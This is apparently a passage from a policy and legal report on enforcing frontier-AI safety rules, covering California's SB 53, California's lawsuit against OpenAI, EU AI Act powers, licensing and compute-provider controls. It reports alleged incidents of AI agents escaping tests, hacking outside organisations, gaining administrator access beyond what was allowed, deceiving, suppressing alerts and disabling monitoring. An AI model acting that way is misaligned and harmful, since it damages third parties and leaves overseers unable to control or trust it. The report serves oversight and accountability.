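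OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and it told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI had set out this reading in the safety report that accompanied the release, before the Midas Project complained, so it is harder to dismiss as an excuse found afterwards. But the company had months to correct an unclear sentence before it became legally binding, and it resolved the doubt in its own favour when it wanted to release a product. The Midas Project's complaint also raised a serious concern, because OpenAI's agents showed deception and evasion of controls in the July attack, although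 GPT-5.3-Codex is not known to have taken part.

If the dispute had reached court, the judge would have had to decide how to interpret unclear wording in OpenAI's safety framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state. But they are also reluctant to punish anyone under a rule that did not give fair warning, which would favour OpenAI. Both principles have some claim to apply, because a safety framework is the company's own text but also the basis for a public penalty. No court has decided the point, but the first principle fits better, since a company can hardly complain that it had no warning of a rule it wrote itself.

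OpenAI could also have disputed whether this particular model, as opposed to its largest, exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because it does not publish the training compute of its models. The attorney general would have needed the company's training records to answer. The penalty would have been perhaps $1 million, but a ruling on how to read frameworks would have been worth far more to the state. No lawsuit under SB 53 over the release is publicly known.

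The same problem would arise in the hypothetical case if the company had written its promise differently:

| Wording of the promise | What the state must prove | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Halt training at the danger level until the model is isolated and monitored | The test result, continued training and the absence of either measure | Strong |
| Halt only if the model can also work unaided for a week | All of that, and the second ability | Depends on a test that the company may never have run |
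| Apply appropriate safeguards at the danger level | That the existing safeguards were not appropriate | Weak, unless experts largely agree |

The second version looks as precise as the first, but each extra condition gives the company another fact to dispute, and the company controls the tests that would establish that fact. SB 53 lets the state object if a framework omits a required topic, but it sets no minimum standard for what the company commits to do.

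SB 53 also lets a company change its promise, provided that it publishes any materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The hypothetical managers received the test result with about 31 days of training left, so they could have amended the framework that afternoon and published the amendment the day before the run ended. A judge might refuse to let a secret amendment replace a published promise, and the old framework, while still on the company's website, could itself be a misleading statement. Still, a legislature could easily close the gap by providing that no weaker commitment takes effect until the company has published it.

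### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general relied mainly on older laws when he sued a frontier developer. The cover page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section that lets public officials abate a public nuisance, but it does not cite SB 53.

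The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and tests models, while assuring the public that it does so under strict control and constant oversight. It also claims that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The state cites another incident in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It also cites one from June in which, according to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, an agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Associated Press reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

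OpenAI told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour since July (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It also told Myrow that it had not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The state's claims remain untested allegations.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state can bring a different case under each term. To show a fraudulent practice, a state prosecutor must prove that OpenAI's statements about safe testing were likely to deceive people, but does not have to find a customer who lost money by believing them. To show an unfair practice, the prosecutor must argue more broadly that the harm outweighs any justification.

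Prosecutors could use the word "unlawful" to bring SB 53 into the case, because courts let them treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice under this law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles an SB 53 violation. In the complaint's introduction, however, the state uses this allegation to show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, a claim it could have made before SB 53 existed. Treating SB 53 breaches as unlawful practices might also fill the gap in that statute's penalty clause. If a developer with $400 million in revenue failed to report an incident, the attorney general could argue that the failure was an unlawful business practice and seek an injunction and the ordinary $2,500 penalty.

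### Why older laws may be stronger

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | Large frontier developers | Any business | Anyone who creates or helps to create the nuisance |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | None | None |
| What the state must prove | A listed violation, such as breaking the framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares |
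| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, and return of money taken unfairly | The cost of removing the nuisance |
| Orders to change conduct | None in the penalty clause | Injunction | Abatement order |

The last row probably explains the choice best. An order to build secure testing environments could prevent another escape, while a $1 million fine would not pay for much prevention. Under the older laws, the state also does not have to argue about training compute or what OpenAI's framework means.

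Even the penalties may be larger under the older law, since the $2,500 maximum applies to each violation and the total depends on how the court counts them. If the court counted each of the 80 occasions on which OpenAI admits having lost control of its agents, the maximum for the two named defendants together would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack would raise it to $3.5 million. If the violation were a misleading statement about safety that a million Californians read, counting each reader would raise it to $5 billion.

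California courts have accepted very large counts of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a companion law on false advertising. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per deceptive communication, which implies about 240,000 violations. A court must weigh the seriousness of the misconduct when it sets the amount. Johnson & Johnson had promoted a product to doctors and patients who needed to know its risks, whereas OpenAI could argue that few people chose ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models.

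The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Nuisance claims traditionally concern problems like a blocked road or a factory that fouls a town's air. According to International Business Times UK, California contends that careless testing could hurt companies, public bodies and ordinary users more than it benefits society. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

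Courts disagree about how far such arguments can go. California's courts have been fairly receptive. In a case that Santa Clara County began in 2000, an appeal court held paint makers responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and sale of lawful products.

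OpenAI's case is in one respect closer to the factory case than to the paint or opioid cases. Paint and opioids did their harm after customers had bought them, whereas OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' computers directly from its own tests. The state's case is weaker on the requirement that a public nuisance affect many people, because the known victims are a handful of organisations. The state therefore has to rely on the risk to everyone else, and OpenAI will presumably answer that it has since repaired the flaws that created that risk.

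Older law would work less well against the hypothetical company, because nobody outside the company has been harmed and a judge would have to treat a test result as a nuisance. SB 53 fits the case better because the broken promise is enough to establish a violation. The unfair competition claim fits better than nuisance but less well than SB 53. If the company advertised its framework and secretly ignored it, the state could argue that this was deceptive without proving any danger, and could seek a court order as well as a fine.

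### Getting the evidence

Before it sued, California subpoenaed OpenAI's records. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state served the subpoena in September, and the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) confirms that it had done so by the end of that month, although some press reports say October. Less than seven weeks later, the state was accusing OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. It alleges that the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

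OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can hold many meetings and still withhold the documents that matter. A subpoena that asks about every loss of control in a year of testing may also take more than seven weeks to answer. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives the obstruction charge as much weight as the missing safeguards, but obstruction is not one of the state's two legal claims. The charge may mainly serve to persuade a judge that the state needs the court's help.

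During discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. The state could therefore learn what OpenAI's staff understood in May and June, which METR's investigation did not cover. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could achieve two things, a fuller account of what happened and an order for better monitoring.

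A trial would also test the evidence in public. Each side could challenge the other's experts, and a judge would have to give reasons for the decision. None of the voluntary arrangements offers this, and SB 53's reports are confidential. But OpenAI can ask the court to seal trade secrets, and Myrow points out that the public will learn much less if the parties settle before trial. The state will have to weigh that loss against the chance that a settlement would bring safeguards sooner.

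### Florida, private plaintiffs and the federal government

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, five months before California did, over its product rather than its laboratory. The complaint accuses the company of releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users, especially children. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims, including negligence, product liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits and an injunction.

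Florida names Altman as a defendant and seeks to hold him personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. If it succeeded, managers at other developers would have a reason to read ambiguous test results more carefully, even if their companies could afford the damages. Florida also treats ChatGPT as a defective product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. A frontier developer could then be liable even if it had fully followed its framework.

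In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court to stop the alleged practices "in the State of Florida". The changes sought include limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A court can enforce such limits by examining a product that anyone can use. An order barring OpenAI from developing frontier models without outside oversight would go much further. A Florida judge would have to justify controlling training in other states, decide who counts as an independent overseer, and find a way to learn whether training had stopped.

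Private plaintiffs have asked for something at least as broad. According to the Russian trade site Sostav, which cites the American publication MediaPost, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California's suit. They want a court to suspend further AI development because, they say, the companies cannot adequately control their systems. Their task is difficult because a private party normally has to show an injury of its own, and a general fear of future systems may not qualify. Courts also prefer forbidding particular conduct to closing down an activity. Hugging Face would have a much easier case for an order, since OpenAI's agents attacked its servers, but such an order might protect only Hugging Face.

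The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into the whole industry. Myrow writes that it followed the July attack, whereas Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The investigation could address OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out, because the FTC can compare several companies' safeguards and require the same of each.

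The FTC can act against deceptive practices, and against unfair ones that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general standard, which makes a large penalty less likely. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order. The agency has recently preferred cases about false claims to cases about what AI products can do, so a case over misleading safety assurances looks more plausible than one over dangerous training.

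The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. To bring criminal charges under it, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. Civil claims about inadequate precautions are better suited to an accident.

### How fast a court can act

Courts can move quickly when someone asks for a temporary order. In a private case against OpenAI, a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to make the company cut off one ChatGPT user and stop him from opening new accounts. Her application, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), is dated 10 April and gives notice of a hearing on 13 April. A state that learned of the hypothetical company's test result could seek a hearing just as soon, with a month of training still to run.

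A hearing doesn't guarantee an order, though, and stopping a $135 million training run is a bigger step for a judge than closing one account. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending. When a public prosecutor sues under a statute that provides for injunctions and will probably win, judges start by assuming that the public's interest outweighs the defendant's. The Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions, which is another reason to prefer it to SB 53.

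California's case against Uber and Lyft shows how long such a lawsuit can take. The state sued the two companies under the Unfair Competition Law on 5 May 2020, in the same San Francisco court, for treating drivers as contractors rather than employees. The judge ordered them to stop on 10 August, 97 days later, which is slightly longer than the hypothetical training run. An appeal court suspended the order, then upheld it in October, and in November voters exempted the companies before the order had taken effect. The facts in this case were largely public, and an enforcer that first had to discover and interpret a secret test result would need more time.

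Final judgments take far longer. Fourteen years after the lead paint suit began, the trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion. The appeal court narrowed the award in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI will have replaced its current models before any comparable process ends. A judgment could still govern how the company tests their successors, and an appeal court's ruling would guide judges in cases against other developers, but both would come too late to affect a model already in training.

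Developers can also use the courts to delay or defeat a law. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes two such challenges by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In late 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and in April 2026 it challenged Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds. SB 53 also depends on compulsory publication, so a developer facing a penalty might raise similar objections. These objections would be weaker against the duty to follow a framework, which concerns what the company does rather than what it must publish.

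### What judges and prosecutors need to know

The July attack has already exposed gaps in prosecutors' technical knowledge. In August, a coalition of attorneys general misidentified the agents' motive. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which had instead escaped from a test. This error would matter in court because some duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market.

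In November 2025, according to Jenner & Block, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. A few specialists can help lawyers ask for the right records, but they will know less about the disputed systems than a frontier developer's staff, who built them and know which logs exist.

A judge faces the same difficulty when writing an order. The court cannot fairly punish OpenAI for disobeying an order unless OpenAI can tell what it forbids. An order to "maintain adequate monitoring" would only restart the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, this time about the judge's wording instead of OpenAI's. A precise order might require OpenAI to cut test computers off from the internet, record every action an agent takes and stop a test until a person has reviewed any alert. But precise orders become outdated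 quickly. Agents may find a way around the required isolation within months, and the state would have to return to court to change the order.

A judge can reduce the problem by appointing an independent expert, or the parties can agree on a monitor who inspects the company and reports regularly. Such a monitor might do much the same work as METR's team at Anthropic, but the company could not end the arrangement at will. If OpenAI refused to let staff speak to the monitor, the state could ask the judge to hold the company in contempt.

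## Enforcement by administrative procedure: the European Union's powers and licensing

A court can appoint a monitor only after someone has sued, but a public agency can demand documents, test a model and order changes on its own authority. Judges become involved only if the company challenges the agency's decision. In the European Union, only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply, according to the Commission.

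### Notification and the right to object

Under *Article 52* (in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, as amended to July 2026), the hypothetical company would have two weeks to notify the Commission once it knew that its model would pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the large run starts, so this company would report 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at about the time training begins and explain how it reached the figure. If it did not notify the Commission, the Commission could still designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the company for the failure.

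The company may argue in its notice that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The hypothetical company's model used twelve times the threshold, so this argument is unlikely to succeed. A developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case. That case improves over time, because the model is compared with the best current models while the threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it.

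Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the company must notify it again when the facts change substantially. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, because of the model's capabilities or impact, the company must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

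### Asking questions and testing the model

Under *Article 91* of the same edition, the Commission can request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It could ask the hypothetical company for every cybersecurity test since the run began and the managers' reasons for continuing.

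Neither this power nor the power to test models lets the AI Office question employees or search offices. According to Mondaq, it can do both when it investigates certain AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot built on the provider's own model. When it investigates the models themselves, it depends more on what the company chooses to write down and hand over. Customers that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office, and a well-supported complaint could give it a reason to start asking questions.

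If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts.

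Before August 2026, the Commission could get access to a model only if its developer offered it, but a refusal can now lead to a fine. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules of procedure that let the Commission demand the model weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the company cannot learn which tests to prepare for. These terms are far better for testers than those OpenAI gave Apollo Research, and the company cannot end the arrangement.

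The Commission can appoint outside experts as testers, but it must consider any contract they have had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have recent arrangements with OpenAI, and METR also has one with Anthropic. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but it could make it difficult to appoint the people who know these systems best.

### Orders, and the gap around Article 55

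The Act's duties for general-purpose models are in three articles. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, such as reducing risks and reporting incidents. Article 93, which covers the measures the Commission can request, treats the three articles differently.

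| Measure | When the Commission can request it |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Steps to reduce risk | Where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Where necessary and appropriate |

The Commission can therefore order a company to write a copyright policy as soon as it sees that none exists, but it must evaluate the model before it can use the same power against a company that ignores a dangerous test result. Legislators may have wanted proof of danger before an agency could interfere with a company's engineering, since the duties in Article 55 are open-ended. But the omission of Article 55 also affects simple duties such as incident reporting. If a company fails to report an incident, the Commission cannot order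 compliance under the first row of the table and would have to ask for the missing facts under Article 91.

The Commission can still enforce Article 55 in other ways. It can fine a provider that infringes "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", which seems broad enough to include Article 55, although no court has yet considered the phrase. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the text does not require an evaluation first. However, these measures all concern the market, so they would not stop a training run.

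The quickest solution may be an agreement. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue, where the hypothetical company might offer to isolate its model and monitor it continuously. The Commission could then make the offer binding and close the matter, then reopen it if the company broke its commitment. A company with a reputation to protect might agree within days, but one that wanted to finish its run could prolong the dialogue in the meantime.

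### Fines and the rights of the company

*Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The fixed sum is the higher cap for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a small laboratory that California could not fine under SB 53 could owe up to €15 million in Europe. For the hypothetical company, the cap is about $600 million, which is too little to deter it.

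The same cap applies to fines for refusing a measure. A company might therefore prefer a fine to recalling a very profitable model, unless the Commission can keep fining it. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which in other EU laws accumulate for each day a company fails to comply, but it does not expressly authorise them or set an amount.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the documents behind the findings, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts of the file. It can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A Commission decision normally stays in force during an appeal unless a judge agrees to suspend it.

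The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each information request restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can therefore punish a violation long after the model involved has become obsolete, which helps with deterrence but does not stop a training run in progress.

### Whether the Act covers a model kept inside the company

All these powers apply only if the Act covers the model, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, reads the exclusion literally and concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that guide its interpretation) supports this view. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute,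 providers' duties apply once they have placed their models on the market.

Other wording favours a broader reading. The same recital, which *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes, excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". A model that also writes code for the company's products has a second purpose. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* also requires providers to reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use.

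The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An earlier set of answers from the Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), went further and exempted models in purely internal systems only if, among other conditions, they posed no systemic risk. Under that condition, almost any use of a frontier model for work in a European office would count as putting it on the market. Neither statement binds the courts.

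*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the fullest analysis of whether the Act covers models that a company's own staff use. Pistillo calls the question open but argues that the Act covers most such models. He would exempt a model only if the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. He also accepts that research, testing and development before staff start using a model arguably fall outside the Act.

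One objection to his view is that the Act refers to "putting into service" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, finds this unpersuasive. A bigger obstacle may be that the definition he quotes covers a system that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". An American developer could fall outside it by keeping its model on computers in California for use by staff there. The Commission would then have to show that the internal work was essential to something the company sold in Europe.

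The hypothetical model is still in training and nobody uses it, so even Pistillo's reading might not cover it yet. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But the narrower reading fits the text better for a model that never reaches the market. The Commission's position would be much stronger if the company released the model in Europe, or if staff had begun using a half-trained version to write software for European customers.

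### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Companies that sign the Code of Practice can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, while other companies must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The AI Office can check signatories against the code, but non-signatories must first explain their own methods and should expect more questions and perhaps more tests. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, the office's help with compliance is intended especially for signatories.

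Article 101 also requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they raise or lower the amount. A company that made an honest effort to follow the code would presumably pay less, but one that signed a precise commitment and ignored it probably would not.

The code contains something close to a rule against excessively risky training. Pistillo cites measures under which signatories will proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the hypothetical company had signed, its managers would have had to determine this before continuing, and a finding that the risks were acceptable would have contradicted their own framework. However, as with voluntary commitments, the company itself decides what is acceptable. Breaching the code also does not automatically breach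 the Act, since the company could try to prove that it had reduced the risk in another way.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed the code and that Elon Musk's X has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The record since August 2026

| 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
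| 29 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 6 November | It sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about agents that escaped from tests |
| 24 November | The Commission receives replies from both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are planned for December or January |

One set of the August requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but it links the figure of 30 to safety questions rather than to training data summaries.

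Virkkunen disclosed the November questions to reporters in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Even truthful answers to an information request cannot supply information that the companies lack.

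Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October and cites unnamed sources for the planned proceedings. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, which KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates to 24 November. As of early December, the Commission had announced no evaluation, order or fine under these powers.

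OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties in Article 55 already applied but the power to fine did not. The Commission would probably respond by focusing on failures that continued after 2 August.

Before the powers began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve", Soares reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By that standard, the Commission has started slowly. On Virkkunen's dating, it sent its specific questions 96 days after the powers began. California had served its subpoena in September, and it sued OpenAI ten days after the Commission's questions. But a fine that a court cancelled for lack of evidence would set a worse tone than a late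 fine, and American threats of retaliation give the Commission another reason to be careful.

Staffing also limits its speed. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly different figure for the evaluation unit. METR assigned six people to Anthropic alone. At that rate, the safety team could examine six developers at once if it did nothing else. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. It is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so its testing capacity was still incomplete in September.

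### The procedure against the clock

Suppose that one of the hypothetical company's testers contacts the AI Office on the day the model crosses the danger level. The company has 31 days of training left. Even if the Act clearly applied and the office hurried, the ordinary procedure might take this long:

| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Information request and reply | 18 | The interval between 6 and 24 November |
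| Assessing the reply and consulting the board | 14 | Assumption |
| Obtaining access to the model | 14 | Assumption |
| Testing | 28 | The 20 business days that the Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators |
| **Earliest order to reduce risk** | **74** | |
| Company's reply to preliminary findings | 21 | Legal minimum |
| **Earliest fine** | **95** | |

The order would arrive six weeks after the run ended. Real cases take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

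The rules of procedure let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. It must find an apparent infringement, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission can, for example, keep a model off the market. It might also be able to order a provider to secure the weights and pause training, since the list of measures is open-ended. This power resembles the one the Commission used against Meta under competition law, and it may be the only way under the Act to stop a 94-day training run in time.

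The Commission's power to order interim measures has two weaknesses. It requires an apparent infringement, and there can be none if the AI Act does not cover a model in training, so the dispute over internal models would return just when the Commission most needed to act. A company could also challenge the power itself, because the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. A judge might decide that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislature had not granted.

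### Permission before training

Under a licensing system, the procedure would take place before the run. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is one of the closest proposals to this in the United States. It would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. But because it would apply at deployment, it would not have stopped the hypothetical run.

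If training required a licence, the hypothetical company would apply for one some months in advance. It would state how much compute it planned to use and where, what it expected the model to be able to do, and how it would protect the weights. The agency could refuse or attach conditions, such as an isolated cluster and continuous monitoring from the day the model crossed the danger level. During the run, inspectors would compare the chip records with the declared compute and read the test results at agreed points. If the company ignored a condition, the agency could suspend the licence, and training would have to stop at once, even if fault was still in dispute.

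Licensing makes delay a problem for the company. Under the AI Act, a company can keep training while a procedure is under way, but with a licence requirement it cannot start until the agency is satisfied, so it has a strong reason to answer questions fully. Licensing also makes violations easier to prove, because an enforcer would need to show only that a company had trained above the threshold without permission, which it can do using compute records.

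Anderljung and colleagues defend licensing by arguing that penalties after the event may come too late. They note that governments already require permission for air travel, power generation, drug manufacture and banking. Most of these licences cover a finished product or service, but theft or internal use can make a model dangerous before its release, so there is a case for licensing development as well. As precedents, the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and registers and inspects laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens.

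They did not think the systems of 2023 justified such a burden, and would reserve licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm. The July attack strengthens their case, because it happened during testing, before any deployment licence would have applied. But it did limited damage, so it is better evidence that developers can lose control of a model than that the consequences would be catastrophic.

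### Objections to licensing

The agency might come to serve the companies it regulates, a problem known as regulatory capture. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would face similar pressure to delegate, because developers employ most of the experts. Established companies might also welcome licensing conditions that newcomers could not afford to meet.

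A high threshold addresses part of this, because only firms able to spend more than $100 million on chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest public support for smaller developers. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to detect. The agency would still need its own experts, because without them it would probably approve whatever the largest applicants proposed. Capture is also possible without licences, since SB 53 already lets each company write the commitments it must keep.

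Licensing each training run could also cause long delays. The American nuclear regulator took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A wait of that length would make most AI training plans worthless. An AI regulator could instead license each developer once, as governments license airlines, and require only a short notice before each run. A legal deadline for decisions would also help, but the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would give companies a reason to overload the regulator with paperwork, while automatic refusal would give the regulator little reason to hurry.

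The most difficult objection is that the agency must decide on an application before the model exists, so it can judge the company's plans and security but can only guess at the model's abilities. Later tests may miss an ability, or the model may behave differently when tested. A licence might then give the public false confidence, and a company could cite official approval in its defence after an accident. A legislature could solve the legal problem by providing that a licence is no defence.

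Granting permission in stages would reduce the uncertainty. The agency might let the hypothetical company train to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, then test the model and decide whether training could continue to 8 × 10^25. At that second stop, the testers' result would have kept the run from resuming until the company had installed its safeguards. If each stop lasted two weeks, 30,000 chips would be idle for a total of 28 days, which would cost about $40 million, or 30 per cent of the chip bill. The company could avoid most of this cost by continuing to train while the agency tested a saved copy, but it would be developing a more capable model before anyone knew whether that copy was safe.

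## Enforcement through cloud providers, chip sales and chip design

When an agency suspends a licence or a judge orders a halt, someone still has to stop the computers. A developer that owns its chips can ignore the order for a while, but if it rents them, the provider can cut off access without the developer's cooperation. Control over computing power can therefore be used to enforce a rule, whether the rule comes from a statute, an agency or a voluntary promise. Compute providers have this control over the chips they rent out, governments have some through limits on chip sales, and manufacturers could build more into the chips.

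### What a compute provider can do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares compute providers to banks and airlines, which already have to identify customers, keep records and turn some people away. It proposes that each provider check who its largest customers are and record how much computing power each one uses. The provider would use these records and basic hardware data to estimate how much compute a large job used and judge whether the job was training an AI model. It would report any mismatch with what the customer had declared, and could restrict or cut off service.

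If the hypothetical company rents its 30,000 chips, the provider could withhold them before the run until the company proves that it has notified the authorities. During the run, the provider could slow the job, take away some of the chips, switch off that one job or close the account. Either of the last two could stop the run on the day the order arrived. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible because providers already control access to their hardware and widely use this power.

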